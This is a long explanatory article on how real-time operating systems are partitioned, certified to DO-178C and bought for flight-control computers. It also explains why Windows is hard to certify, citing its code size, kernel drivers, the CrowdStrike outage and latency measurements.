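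Now suppose that, 16 milliseconds into the frame, the maintenance program enters a loop that never ends:

1. The program keeps looping until 20 milliseconds, when a hardware timer interrupts the processor. The program runs without the privileges it would need to block the timer.
2. The kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers, gives the memory management unit the table for flight control, and starts the flight-control program. It doesn't need the maintenance program to finish or to cooperate.
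3. Flight control runs at 20 and 30 milliseconds, and at 40, when the next frame begins. Displays run in their usual slots too.
4. At 55 milliseconds, the maintenance program gets its next slot and goes on looping. It wastes 5 milliseconds in every 40, all of them its own.
5. The kernel's health monitor notices that a maintenance task has missed its deadline and takes the action that the integrator chose in advance. Here, that might be to restart the maintenance partition and record the fault.

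The stuck program can't delay flight control beyond what the schedule allows. It might call the kernel just before the 20-millisecond mark and hold up the switch until the call ends, so every call must have a known time limit. If the longest call takes 50 microseconds, it fits within the spare half-millisecond. The maintenance program will also have filled the cache with its own data, so flight control may run more slowly at first. Engineers have to include this slowdown in the 4.5 milliseconds, or have the kernel empty the cache at each switch and count the time that takes.

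Fixed priorities alone would also have protected flight control from a simple endless loop in a less important task, although any task with a lower priority than the stuck one would never have run again. They would not have protected flight control from a program that raised its own priority or never released a lock.

The schedule also has drawbacks. If the displays finish their work early, the rest of their slot is wasted. A sensor reading that arrives just after flight control has collected its inputs must wait almost 10 milliseconds for the next slot, and the new command may take another 5 to calculate. Together these make up the 15-millisecond delay in the damping example, which doesn't include delays in the sensors and actuators. If the flight-control program needs more than its own 5 milliseconds, the kernel will stop it at the end of the slot, before it has finished.

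### When several cores share a memory

This protection depends on only one program running at a time. Most modern processors have several cores, which run programs simultaneously but share the main memory, the connection to it and often a cache. When two cores try to read memory at the same moment, one has to wait.

Suppose that flight control has one core to itself and maintenance runs on another. In each cycle, flight control reads main memory 10,000 times at 100 nanoseconds per read, which takes 1 millisecond in total. If every read has to wait for one from the other core, the cycle takes 5.5 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and flight control misses its deadline. If every read has to wait for one from each of three other cores, the cycle could take 7.5 milliseconds. A maintenance program stuck in a loop that constantly reads memory could cause this kind of delay while staying within its partition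 and its allotted time. The figures are invented, and real processors share memory in more complicated ways, which their makers often do not publish.

EASA and the FAA have issued almost identical guidance on multi-core processors. EASA published *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* in 2022, and the FAA published AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*, in 2024. Both documents warn that programs may take much longer to run when other cores are active. They apply when at least two cores are active and the hardware or any of the software is Level A, B or C. Applicants may propose another method of compliance.

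| What the applicant must do | Levels A and B | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the processor, its software and how programs will share its resources | Yes | Yes |
| Fix and record the processor's settings | Yes | Yes |
| Find every channel through which programs on different cores can interfere, and verify the remedy | Yes | Optional, unless the safety analysis requires partitioning |
| Show that total demand for memory and connections never exceeds supply | Yes | No |
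| Show that all programs work correctly and finish in time with everything running | Yes | Yes |
| Test the exchange of data and control between programs, including across cores | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and contain failures of the processor | Yes | No |
| Summarise how the project met each objective | Yes | Yes |

Finding every interference channel is probably the hardest of these tasks, because an applicant can't easily show that none were missed. The FAA considers tests on the real processor more likely than simulations to find errors, since a simulation may not reproduce the chip's proprietary internal mechanisms. It also suggests a "safety net", separate equipment that detects abnormal processor behavior and limits the damage, whatever the cause.

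If an applicant shows that no partition can exceed its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or fully loaded, each supplier may test its own programs and calculate their running times separately. Otherwise, any program still exposed to interference must be tested with all the others running, and a change to one program may require retesting others.

Both agencies assume that each program stays on the core where it started. An operating system that moves running programs between cores, as desktop systems do to balance the load, falls outside the guidance unless the applicant can show that the moves are restricted enough to keep the behaviour predictable. The rules do not apply between cores in lockstep, which run the same software on the same inputs so that the computer can compare their outputs. An applicant can also switch off all but one core, but the chip then loses most of its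 performance.

### Flight computers without a commercial operating system

Many flight-control computers run a simple loop of tasks without a commercial operating system. A computer that does only one job doesn't need an operating system to keep programs apart.

Airbus is the best-documented example. Traverse and colleagues call the timing of its flight-control functions very simple, with the computer repeating operations in a fixed order at a fixed period. The simpler of the two programs that Souyris and colleagues analysed works this way. They do not name its function, but it is probably flight-control software or something very close to it, because Airbus generated it from diagrams in the SCADE language and ran it on a PowerPC, as it did with the software of the A380's primary flight-control computers.

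The program has 24 tasks. A clock starts one at each tick, in order, and returns to the first after the 24th. This cycle repeats until someone switches off the aircraft's electrical power. No task can interrupt another. Some pieces of code run every 2 ticks, and others every 4, 8 or 24. If a tick lasted 5 milliseconds, the most frequent code would run every 10 milliseconds and the least frequent every 120.

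The only timing requirement is that each task finish before the next tick. Priority inversion can't happen, because no task interrupts another. Tasks can't deadlock either, because each finishes before the next begins and never waits for a lock. Much of Halwan and Krodel's list therefore doesn't apply, and there is far less code to review and test at Level A.

A stuck task would stop all the others in the loop. Airbus deals with this outside the loop. Each flight-control computer pairs a command channel with a separately programmed monitor, and each channel has a watchdog, a device that detects when a program has stopped running normally. If the channels disagree, relays disconnect the computer and another takes over. In *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) report that the A320 has five such computers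 and can fly safely on any one of them. The computers are of two types, one built around the Motorola 68010 processor and the other around the Intel 80186. These early-1980s chips had modest power, but it was enough for the A320's control laws.

A loop becomes awkward as the software grows, because programmers have to cut long calculations into pieces that fit between ticks, and a new function may force them to rearrange the whole list. Without partitions, every program in the loop also has to meet the certification requirements of the most critical one. That is acceptable for a computer that only flies the aircraft but expensive for one that also runs displays, communications and maintenance.

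Even then, the operating system does not have to be a commercial product. The Boeing 777's Airplane Information Management System, which is separate from the primary flight-control computers, combines functions such as flight, thrust and communications management on shared computers. Honeywell built the system and wrote its own partitioning operating system, DEOS, for it before ARINC 653 existed. Krodel and Romanski describe DEOS as a precursor of that specification.

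## How is a real-time operating system certified and bought?

A company that buys a real-time operating system for a flight-control computer pays for a restricted version of the program and its life-cycle data. Without that data, the company would have to review and test someone else's code before it could seek approval for its own equipment.

### What the package contains

VxWorks, from the American company Wind River, is a widely used system. According to Wind River's *VxWorks Cert Edition*, the company sells Level A evidence for it as an option. The package includes the required DO-178C documents, the source code, the tests and their results, records of code and test reviews, coverage listings for the compiled code, and a vulnerability analysis. Links connect each requirement to its design, code and tests. For VxWorks 653, the edition for partitioned computers, the disc of evidence held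 more than 70,000 linked files, according to George Romanski in Power Systems Design. Romanski headed Verocel, which prepares such evidence for Wind River.

The version of a real-time operating system used in flight has fewer features than the one programmers work with. Lynx Software Technologies' *LynxOS-178* describes a competing system whose development version includes command shells, debuggers and extra drivers. The production version leaves these out because they have no DO-178C evidence.

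The buyer also needs to know which work remains. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular known as AC 20-148, the supplier states for each objective whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, and what the applicant must still do. For an elevator computer, the statement might include these entries:

| What someone must show | Credit | What the supplier provides | What the applicant still does |
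|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel's code complies with its low-level requirements | Full | Review records | Confirms the supplier's assumptions, such as the compiler and its settings |
| The kernel copes with abnormal inputs | Partial | Tests and results for each kernel call | Repeats the affected tests on the elevator computer |
| The kernel's requirements trace to the system requirements | None | The kernel's requirements | Links them to the requirements for the elevator computer |

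The applicant must also analyse timing, memory use and the exchange of data between the kernel and other programs, because these depend on the finished computer.

An advertisement that calls a system "certifiable" may mean that nobody has done much of the certification work yet. In McHale's *Real-time operating system vendors rush to comply with DO-178B*, the software consultant Tony Baghai estimated that compliance took almost three years, and that most vendors had tested only 30 to 35% of their system and left the rest to the customer. His estimates date from about 2001, and his firm belonged to a competing supplier.

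### How Wind River adapted VxWorks

Wind River did not write VxWorks for safety-critical use. *Certification of an operating system as a reusable component* (Romanski, 2002) describes a project that began in late 1999 to select a suitable subset of VxWorks and re-engineer Level A evidence for it. Honeywell had already certified a flight management system that ran on VxWorks, but only to Level C and as part of its own project.

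According to Parkinson and Gasperoni, in *High-Integrity Systems Development for Integrated Modular Avionics using VxWorks and GNAT*, engineers went through the whole source code of VxWorks 5.4 several times, along with its code for PowerPC processors. They excluded functions that could make the system less predictable or fragment its memory. Wind River's product manager, Joseph Wlad, listed the main removals in Adams (2001), in *COTS Software*:

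- **Memory routines.** Programs may request memory only during start-up. They then call a function that ends this phase, after which the kernel refuses further requests and will not create or delete tasks.
- **Object-oriented functions.** The subset had no support for C++, a language whose programs often create and delete objects as they run, which takes and releases memory. The current edition supports part of the language.
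- **Networking.** Network code is usually large and has to handle traffic that arrives at unpredictable times.

Wlad called the process arduous because Wind River wanted to keep as many functions as possible and still have a true subset of the commercial product. A program written for the subset can then also run on ordinary VxWorks.

Automatic tools ran the tests and collected the MC/DC results. The tools could not record coverage for a few pieces of code, such as code that ran when the processor entered or left an interrupt handler while the kernel was starting. Engineers justified that code by hand.

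The project produced its certification evidence after the code was written, the reverse of the usual order. Requirements written by reading the code can repeat its mistakes, and so can tests written that way. Independent review is the main protection against this. The team also had no aircraft to supply system requirements, so a later applicant had to link the software's requirements to those of an aircraft.

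The first customer, which appeared as the project was ending, was the Wide Area Augmentation System, a ground-based network that improves the accuracy of satellite navigation. Engineers added some library functions and the software for a particular PowerPC board, then submitted the combination for approval. Wlad said FAA audits in April and July 2001 produced no findings. Aviation Today later reported that the system had passed its audit at Level B, one level below Wind River's target.

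### Reusing the evidence on another aircraft

Before 2004, the FAA had no procedure for transferring accepted software data directly from one company's project to another's. A supplier had to resubmit the data each time or trace it back through the earlier approval. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) explains that a second user also needed access to data that the first often considered a trade secret. An engineering manager at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, said that moving to a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification.

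AC 20-148 works as follows:

1. The supplier, the applicant and the FAA agree at the start that they will treat the component as reusable.
2. The FAA examines it as part of a real project. Only after approving the aircraft or equipment does it send the supplier an acceptance letter.
3. A later applicant can use the unchanged component, within the limits in the letter, without another FAA review of its data.
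4. That applicant still checks that the component suits the new aircraft and completes the objectives with partial or no credit.

The supplier must keep a list of everyone who uses the component, and users must report problems to the supplier and the FAA. If the FAA orders a correction to one aircraft system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status for everyone.

Aviation Week reported that LynuxWorks, now Lynx Software Technologies, received an acceptance letter for LynxOS-178. Avionics Today's *LynxOS RTOS Ready for Market Entry* (2014) calls LynxOS-178 the first off-the-shelf system to obtain one. It was probably the first operating system, rather than the first component, to receive one, because a voice-compression module had received a letter in January 2005.

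Other companies doubted that the procedure would save money. BAE Systems considered using it for its own operating system in the S-92 helicopter's flight controls and found that it would cost more than the traditional approach. A BAE director thought the procedure could pay off across four or five similar applications. The FAA still lists the circular as active, although its text refers to DO-178B.

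### What a new processor or board changes

When software moves to a different processor but its source code stays the same, its requirements, design and many of its reviews can remain valid. But the new processor usually needs a different executable, and tests of the old executable do not show that the new one works. In its guidance, the FAA asks applicants to consider how much coverage analysis to repeat, whether unused code could now run by accident, and whether the new computer has enough processing time and memory. Changing the compiler or its settings raises similar questions.

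Suppliers try to keep hardware-dependent code separate from the rest of the operating system. In LynxOS-178, the kernel and the standard system services can be reused. The processor support, the board support package (which starts and controls the hardware on a particular board) and the device drivers may change. This hardware-dependent code can stop the flight-control program as easily as the kernel can, so it needs evidence to the same level. Wind River sells a separate licence to the evidence for the software on one Curtiss-Wright board.

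A buyer has to choose the processor and the operating system together, because even a large supplier does not have certification evidence for every processor. Green Hills Software's *The Elusive 64-Bit RTOS for DO-178C DAL A Avionics* reports that the company's 64-bit system is certified to Level A on Arm processors, but that packages for Intel and Power processors are still in preparation.

Application programs can also benefit from a stable operating system. DDC-I's *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026) describes a way to link programs to the operating system without recompiling them, so a certified program can keep the same executable. Engineers still have to integrate the program and repeat some tests.

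### Which aircraft use them

Statements from buyers are more useful than the long customer lists that suppliers publish. *COTS Operating Systems* (Adams, 2005) draws on interviews with several avionics makers, held while Boeing was developing the 787. GE, which took over one of those makers, later confirmed its choice of operating system. The US Air Force named another product in a purchase notice published by SAM Daily, *Integrity-178 and GHNet-178 Software Licenses and Maintenance* (2021).

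| Operating system | Supplier | Use | Confirmation from outside the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VxWorks 653 | Wind River | Boeing 787 common core system, which runs 80 to 100 programs, including landing gear and hydraulics management | Smiths Aerospace, in Adams; GE |
| INTEGRITY-178B | Green Hills Software | Boeing 787 flight-control electronics | Honeywell, in Adams |
| INTEGRITY-178 | Green Hills Software | Onboard software of the C-130J transport | US Air Force, in SAM Daily |
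| LynxOS-178 | Lynx Software Technologies | Displays of the Challenger 300 business jet, originally under the name VMOS | Rockwell Collins, in Aviation Today |
| Deos | DDC-I, originally Honeywell | Flight controls of the Embraer 170 and 190 | Adams |

PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, is another partitioning system for avionics.

The 787 and Embraer entries show that manufacturers choose commercial or formerly in-house operating systems for flight control. For the 787, Honeywell planned to run INTEGRITY-178B in modules spread across four cabinets, which would send commands to the electronics that drive the actuators. Adams wrote this several years before the aircraft flew, so it is evidence of what Honeywell selected, but not of what every later version used. Two other claims have weaker support because they come from the sellers. Wind River's *Safety-Critical Software Development for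 Integrated Modular Avionics* also lists the Airbus A330 tanker among the company's customers, and Green Hills Software's *Northrop Grumman Relies on INTEGRITY-178 tuMP RTOS for the First Production Delivery* (2026) announces the operating system's use in a military navigation unit.

Honeywell wrote its own operating system and tools for the Boeing 777's information management system, but bought an operating system for the 787. Its director of Boeing business development explained why the company didn't write another: "It costs a lot of money, and it's not our core business." Companies still write small systems of their own, however. Rockwell Collins used in-house programs in the 787's weather radar and network switches. These programs had no file systems and couldn't create processes.

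### Prices and dependence on one supplier

Suppliers rarely publish their prices. Adams reported in 2001 that an off-the-shelf system could cost millions of dollars for a complex project. A LynuxWorks vice president told Aviation Today that one person could get through about 20 lines of code a day at Level A, and that a kernel might have 100,000 to 200,000 lines. At 220 working days a year, one person would need 23 to 45 years. The company now cites rates as low as 125 lines a month on its website, and at that rate the work would take 67 to 133 years. The company has a reason to emphasise the effort because it sells a way to avoid it, but either estimate explains why a buyer might pay millions.

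A US Navy purchase in May 2026 shows how suppliers charge separately for individual computers, the project and maintenance. According to Govly's *Wind River VxWorks 653 Software Licenses and Maintenance* (2026), the Navy wanted two permanent licences, each tied to one computer, a permanent licence for the project, and yearly maintenance for all three. The software had to support Level B certification of a ground-based system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid other traffic. The Navy intended to negotiate with a single reseller, according to the official notice, SAM Daily's *VxWorks License* (2026).

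Licences for older or uncertified versions can be much cheaper. The US Army's vehicle command agreed to pay $51,250 for VxWorks 5.4.2 in September 2021, according to SAM Daily's *VxWorks 5.4.2* (2021). Bid Banana's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source LynxOS v7.0.0 and v7.3.1* (2026) gives the Navy's estimate of $37,044.72 for a LynxOS 7 renewal for its MH-60 helicopters. LynxOS 7 is a different product from LynxOS-178, and neither figure is a guide to the price of a Level A package.

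The Army bought a release of VxWorks 5.4 more than 20 years after Wind River began adapting that version for certification, which also shows how long customers need support. Changing supplier is expensive because programs, tools and evidence depend on the operating system. In SamSearch's *Wind River Software Maintenance and Licenses* (2025), a Navy undersea warfare centre insisted on VxWorks because a change would bring "substantial costs and unacceptable schedule impacts". Changing the operating system in certified avionics would also require new integration evidence.

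A supplier may go out of business before the aircraft leaves service, so AC 20-148 requires suppliers to maintain the data needed for later changes. The supplier may keep some of this data, such as source code, in escrow, where the applicant can access it under agreed conditions. The supplier and applicant also need a legal agreement on continuing support.

The US military tries to reduce its dependence on individual suppliers through the Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE), a standard for the interfaces between avionics programs and the software beneath them. The standard draws on ARINC 653 and POSIX. Lynx Software Technologies reports that LynxOS-178 conforms to version 3.1 on Arm, Intel and PowerPC processors. A program that uses only these interfaces should need fewer changes to run on a competitor's system. But two kernels with the same interface can differ in timing and error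 handling, so the applicant still has to test the program on the new one, and the certification evidence is harder to reuse than the code.

### Security updates and frozen versions

A certified version of an operating system may stay the same for years, but researchers keep finding new security flaws. The FAA's acceptance letter applies only to the unchanged component, so even a small security fix requires a change impact analysis, new verification and acceptance in another project. Each aircraft manufacturer then has to update its own evidence and equipment. Removing functions reduces the number of fixes needed, since a flaw in network code can't affect a computer without that code. Partitioning also helps when engineers can fix a flaw by replacing one program without changing the kernel.

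Changes in cryptography standards can force military aircraft programs to recertify software. An aircraft computer can check a digital signature before it accepts new software, to confirm that the software came from the manufacturer. Many signatures use RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break, so the US National Security Agency has chosen replacement algorithms in a set called CNSA 2.0. *Trimming wolfCrypt to PQC for DO-178* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) gives two deadlines. From 1 January 2027, new national security systems must comply by default, and by 2030 they must use only CNSA 2.0 algorithms to sign software and firmware. The paper includes military avionics among these systems and notes that airframes last 30 to 50 years. An RSA check certified today will therefore probably need replacing while the aircraft is in service, when recertification is most expensive.

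On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). AI companies had told the US government about discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). Officials saw no immediate threat.

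One solution is to certify as little cryptography as possible. The aircraft only has to check signatures, which equipment on the ground can create. Ishikiriyama's company, wolfSSL, sells a cryptographic library that can leave out the code for creating keys and signatures. With a signature method called LMS, the remaining code mostly repeats one kind of calculation and has no unbounded loops, so its worst-case execution time is also easier to analyse.

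Ishikiriyama expects the NSA's choice of algorithms to remain stable for the life of an aircraft's approval, which is a long time to rely on one set. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers the ability to switch algorithms more important than confidence in any one of them. A second algorithm adds code to certify, but an aircraft with only one needs a certified update if that algorithm fails. Engineers can limit the certification work in either case by keeping the signature check in a separate component with its own requirements and tests.

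### A kernel with a mathematical proof

seL4 is a small open-source kernel with a proof that a computer has checked. The proof connects a formal specification to the C code and then to the compiled program, so users do not have to trust the compiler or linker. Further proofs show that the specification has certain security properties, such as preventing information from leaking between programs. seL4 developers argue that this is stronger evidence than DO-178C requires for correctness. For the properties it covers, they are right.

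An applicant could use the proofs to help meet several objectives for requirements, architecture and partitioning. But the specification might not match what the aircraft needs. If it allowed flight control to wait for a message without a time limit, the kernel could follow it exactly and the elevator command could still arrive late. A proof that a kernel call gives the right result also does not show how long the call takes.

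The proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code, the assembly code, and devices that access memory directly. Under DO-333, the applicant must justify those assumptions and may need to qualify Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the proof. Because Isabelle/HOL generates none of the kernel's code, TQL-4 or TQL-5 would be enough at Level A. The developers believe it could meet the requirements, but they know of no DO-178C project that has qualified it.

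The rest of DO-178C still applies, from the plans and independent quality assurance to tests on the computer that will fly.

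## What stops Windows from flying the aircraft?

No rule bans Windows from aircraft, and at least one certified avionics product has run on it at Level D. At Level A, an applicant would need detailed evidence about how Microsoft wrote and checked Windows. The applicant would also have to show an upper limit on the system's response time, and Microsoft does not promise one.

### Requirements and review records

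An applicant who buys VxWorks can also buy its requirements, reviews and test results. Microsoft sells no such package for Windows. It has let some governments and large customers read the source code, but a Level A reviewer needs more than code. To check the function that wakes a program after 10 milliseconds, for example, the reviewer needs a requirement that states how late the wake-up may be, and the applicant needs the record of an independent check of the function against that requirement.

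Microsoft's public documentation does not fill this gap, because Microsoft writes it for people who use the functions, not for people who have to verify them. After Microsoft added priority inheritance to an edition of Windows 10, a developer named Lensink found "very little further explanation" and asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Priority Inheritance for mutexes in windows 10*, whether the feature covered all programs or only time-critical ones.

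The applicant could try to reconstruct the missing records from the code. Krodel warned in the FAA's 2001 survey that this can take as much effort as writing new software. Wind River did this for VxWorks, but it owned the code and could delete whatever was too hard to justify.

The survey found that off-the-shelf products typically did not meet the requirements for Level A. Many of the vendors Krodel contacted had never heard of MC/DC. Level B was hardly easier to meet, since it drops little besides MC/DC. One manufacturer of large aircraft had decided against off-the-shelf software for its in-house work, largely because of the Level A requirements.

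Krodel interviewed a few people and called the result a snapshot. The finding also concerns products that were not written with DO-178B in mind. It is a poor guide to how often those products failed, since an operating system can be reliable and still lack the evidence DO-178B requires. Vendors had little reason to produce that evidence for avionics. They were more willing to give validation data to makers of medical devices, who sold far more units at high mark-ups.

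### Millions of lines to test

Commonly cited estimates put the whole of Windows at around 50 million lines of code. At 20 lines a day, the LynuxWorks vice president's estimate for Level A work, and 220 working days a year, Windows would take

50,000,000 / (20 × 220) ≈ 11,400 person-years.

That overstates the task, because a flight-control computer does not need most of Windows. Even if the applicant needed only a tenth of the code, the work would take more than 1,100 person-years, and the result would apply to one version.

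The other nine-tenths would be hard to remove. Wind River could edit its own source code, but a buyer of Windows can remove only what Microsoft has made removable. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021* describes Removable Packages, a feature that lets a device's administrator remove some components. This edition is for makers of fixed-purpose equipment, such as cash machines and factory controllers. The feature does not let the buyer edit the kernel. The applicant needs evidence that each remaining unused function cannot start by accident, as for any deactivated code.

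### Other companies' code in the kernel

A driver is the software that operates one device, such as a network card. Many Windows drivers run inside the kernel, where memory protection does not separate them from the kernel or from each other. A mistake in one can crash the computer or delay every program. The applicant would therefore need Level A evidence for each of these drivers from the company that wrote it.

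The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows how far such a mistake can spread. CrowdStrike sells security software with a driver in the Windows kernel, and that day it sent customers a data file that called for 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. The driver read past the end of the list of inputs, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights because computers on the ground had stopped working, though aircraft already in the air kept flying.

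The CrowdStrike outage is limited evidence against Windows, because CrowdStrike made the mistake and any operating system that lets third-party code run in its kernel has the same risk. In 2025 Microsoft began testing a way for security products to run outside the kernel. In any case, an aircraft manufacturer would not install a security product that downloads files without approval. The closest parallel in DO-178C is its treatment of settings files, which the applicant must verify even if the program that reads them has not changed.

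### Updates

Microsoft released version 1903 of Windows 10 in May 2019 and version 1909 six months later. IntervalZero sells a real-time add-on for Windows and tests it on each release. According to its *RTX64 Support for Windows 10 Updates*, the company had stopped testing on both versions by the end of May 2021 because their servicing had ended. An applicant could hardly finish a Level A project using such a version before its servicing ended.

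Microsoft offers equipment makers a long-term edition of Windows with ten years of support, which 95twr (2021) announced in *Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021 has gone RTM for OEMs*, a post on a Microsoft blog. Elbacom, a distributor, describes the edition as free of forced upgrades in *Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021*. Microsoft still corrects it, and IntervalZero lists a revised build from May 2025, more than three years after the release. The applicant can decline such corrections and keep one version, as companies do with certified real-time systems.

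Updates are therefore probably the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. An applicant who declines updates has to accept known security flaws or show that nobody can reach those flaws on the aircraft. Ten years of support is also short compared with the life of an airframe.

### No upper limit on response time

No amount of evidence about how Microsoft wrote Windows would help if the system responded too late. For example, *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) tested the control work of a small drone whose control loop had a deadline of 4 milliseconds.

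Jones, at Microsoft, and Regehr, at the University of Virginia, measured delays in Windows NT while Microsoft was developing NT's successor, Windows 2000. Their test program, described in *The Problems You're Having May Not Be the Problems You Think*, was set to run a short piece of code every millisecond. It had the highest real-time priority and almost nothing to do. The table shows typical ten-second runs on two computers. NT 5.0 was an early build of Windows 2000.

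| Computer | Version | Average gap between runs | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro | NT 4.0 | 1.0 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Pentium Pro | NT 5.0 | 1.0 ms | 18.1 ms |
| Pentium II | NT 4.0 | 1.0 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Pentium II | NT 5.0 | 1.0 ms | 2.4 ms |

The averages are identical, so they don't show the 18-millisecond gap. The driver of an old network card caused it. Some versions of the card occasionally locked up, so the driver reset it whenever ten seconds passed without incoming data, and each reset took 17 milliseconds. Unplugging the network cable therefore made the computer's timing less steady, though many people expected the opposite. Another network driver spent 6 to 7 milliseconds every five seconds checking its connection speed.

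Some video cards caused longer delays. To gain a few percentage points on a speed test, their manufacturers had left out a check on whether the card was ready for another command. When the user dragged a large window across the screen, one such card stopped the whole computer, including the clock interrupts, for 25 to 30 milliseconds at a time.

The network delays came from deferred procedure calls, a feature that Microsoft recommended for real-time work. A Windows driver is supposed to do very little in its interrupt handler and leave the rest to one of these calls, which runs soon afterwards. Microsoft's article *Real-Time Systems and Microsoft Windows NT* lists the calls as a benefit because they keep interrupt handlers short. But Windows runs all the waiting calls before it starts the next program, whatever that program's priority, and does not limit how long they take.

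A 17-millisecond delay would make a flight-control program that runs every 10 milliseconds miss one or two commands, and a 30-millisecond delay would make it miss up to three. An airliner would probably survive that. Its designers could choose a better network card, but Jones and Regehr found the causes of the delays only by measuring particular cards, and nearly all their initial guesses were wrong. They concluded that NT could not guarantee a response in less than tens of milliseconds, though they thought its basic structure was capable of fast responses and many of the faults were easy to fix.

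Cota-Robles and Held, two engineers at Intel, tested NT against Windows 98 under heavier loads in *A Comparison of Windows Driver Model Latency Performance*. They found that an ordinary speed test put the two systems within 20% of each other, but for the most urgent tasks inside the kernel, the longest delays on NT were about a hundredth as long as on Windows 98. On Windows 98, such a task could wait 84 milliseconds at some point in a week of heavy gaming or web browsing. For an audio program that ran every 16 milliseconds, a 16-millisecond delay would occur about once in 44 minutes on a plain installation, and once in 16 seconds with an optional virus scanner running.

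Recent studies of Windows tend to report averages, because they serve people who can tolerate an occasional delay. *It's About Time*, a study of equipment for speech research, measured how long a computer took to play a speaker's voice back. The average was 11 to 19 milliseconds, depending on the settings, and was the same on Windows 7 and Windows 10. These times include delays from the sound equipment as well as Windows. *In COM we trust* compared the timing of signals that laboratory computers send to mark events in an experiment. Through a parallel port, Windows took 0.210 milliseconds on average and Linux 0.212. But with one combination of device and control method, Windows produced many unusually long delays and Linux did not.

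The cause that Jones and Regehr described still exists. Microsoft's guidelines allow a driver 100 microseconds for an interrupt handler or a deferred call, according to Terhell, who writes tools for measuring these delays. Many drivers take longer, and those for Wi-Fi, storage and batteries are among the worst. Some delays are outside Microsoft's control. The computer's firmware can interrupt Windows at any moment, and an overheated processor may stop for several milliseconds to cool down.

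### What Microsoft offers for real-time work

In 2021 Microsoft introduced "soft real-time" in Windows 10 IoT Enterprise. Unlike hard real-time systems, soft ones can miss a deadline without failing. Microsoft's *The hard and soft facts behind ‘real time’* compares missing a hard deadline to missing a train, and missing a soft one to reaching a coffee shop a little after four.

The feature addresses several weaknesses of NT by letting a device maker reserve processor cores for urgent programs, send interrupts to other cores and use priority inheritance. According to Microsoft's *Developing a Soft Real-Time Application*, a program gets real-time performance only by running on the reserved cores with a priority between 16 and 31. The document gives no maximum delay that a developer could use in a timing analysis. A distributor's guide, *Device Lockdown*, recommends the feature for uses in which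 "minimal, infrequent delays are acceptable".

Reserved cores still share memory with the others, so a busy program on another core can slow down the urgent one. The urgent program may also have to wait inside the kernel. For example, it might call a Windows function to open a file while a less important program is using the same internal record. Unless the kernel's developers wrote that function with deadlines in mind, the urgent program waits for as long as the other one takes. Bassov, a contributor to a forum for driver developers, argued that Microsoft would therefore have to rewrite the whole kernel to provide real-time guarantees.

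Terhell is more optimistic and thinks a company that chooses the motherboard, drivers and power settings can build a Windows system that reliably meets its deadlines. But the proof would be statistics from test runs, and Terhell concedes that a supplier may feel uneasy about offering a guarantee on that basis. An applicant for Level A would have the same difficulty, because tests may not reveal the longest possible delay. Kithara's *Deterministic Real-Time Execution on Windows Systems* (2026) makes this argument about industrial computers. Kithara sells real-time software for Windows, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the same reasoning applies to aviation.

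Real-time add-ons can run a separate real-time operating system beside Windows on the same computer. A manufacturer could run flight control on that system and the displays on Windows. Flight control would then depend on the add-on, which would need its own Level A evidence. The applicant would also have to show that Windows could not take the add-on's memory or processor time. IntervalZero's *Causes and Management of Interrupt Latencies* warns that Windows and its drivers may block interrupts for up to 100 milliseconds, a delay the add-on has to prevent.

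### Invalid inputs

Windows has done better in robustness tests. In 2000, Philip Koopman's group at Carnegie Mellon University published Windows results from Ballista, the tool that had crashed several POSIX systems by feeding them invalid values. The group ran more than two million tests on 237 functions, using six versions of Windows and one of Linux.

| System | Did any test crash the whole computer? |
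|---|---|
| Windows 95 | Yes |
| Windows 98 | Yes |
| Windows 98 Second Edition | Yes |
| Windows CE | Yes |
| Windows NT 4.0 | No |
| Windows 2000 | No |
| Linux | No |

Very simple programs were enough to bring down the systems that crashed. Among the systems that did not crash, Linux was better at reporting invalid system calls in a way that let the program recover, while Windows NT and Windows 2000 were better at handling invalid values in standard C functions.

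These results show that not every version of Windows was fragile, and that "Windows" is too broad a label, since NT and Windows 98 shared a name and many programs but had different kernels. For certification, though, the tests cover only part of what a robustness test must establish. Ballista detects crashes, hangs and missing error reports without a specification of what each function should do. A DO-178C test compares the software's response with a requirement, and a buyer of Windows does not have the requirements.

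### An avionics product on Windows NT

The FAA's survey also describes a Windows product that was certified. A supplier to a manufacturer of small aircraft had built a Level D product on Windows NT 4.0 with Service Pack 4. By 2001 the supplier had sold more than 200 units, and the product had been in operation for over three years. Microsoft took no part in the certification, and the supplier had not asked it for requirements, design or code.

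This was possible because Level D requires little evidence about the code itself. In March 1999 the FAA had made it even easier to use existing software at this level by telling applicants that such software inherently met three of DO-178B's objectives, which deal with low-level requirements and source code. The survey describes another Level D product whose maker had only the operating system's user manual and compiled program, and wrote the tests from the manual.

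The supplier also protected the rest of the aircraft from Windows by partitioning the product from a Level C application and safeguarding the data that passed through NT. Krodel classes the data protection scheme as a kind of wrapper but does not describe it in detail. One type of wrapper attaches a check code to each item of data before it enters the untrusted software, then checks that the code still matches the data when it comes out. If Windows altered an altitude from 5,000 to 6,000 feet, the code would no longer match, and the product could blank the figure instead of showing a false one.

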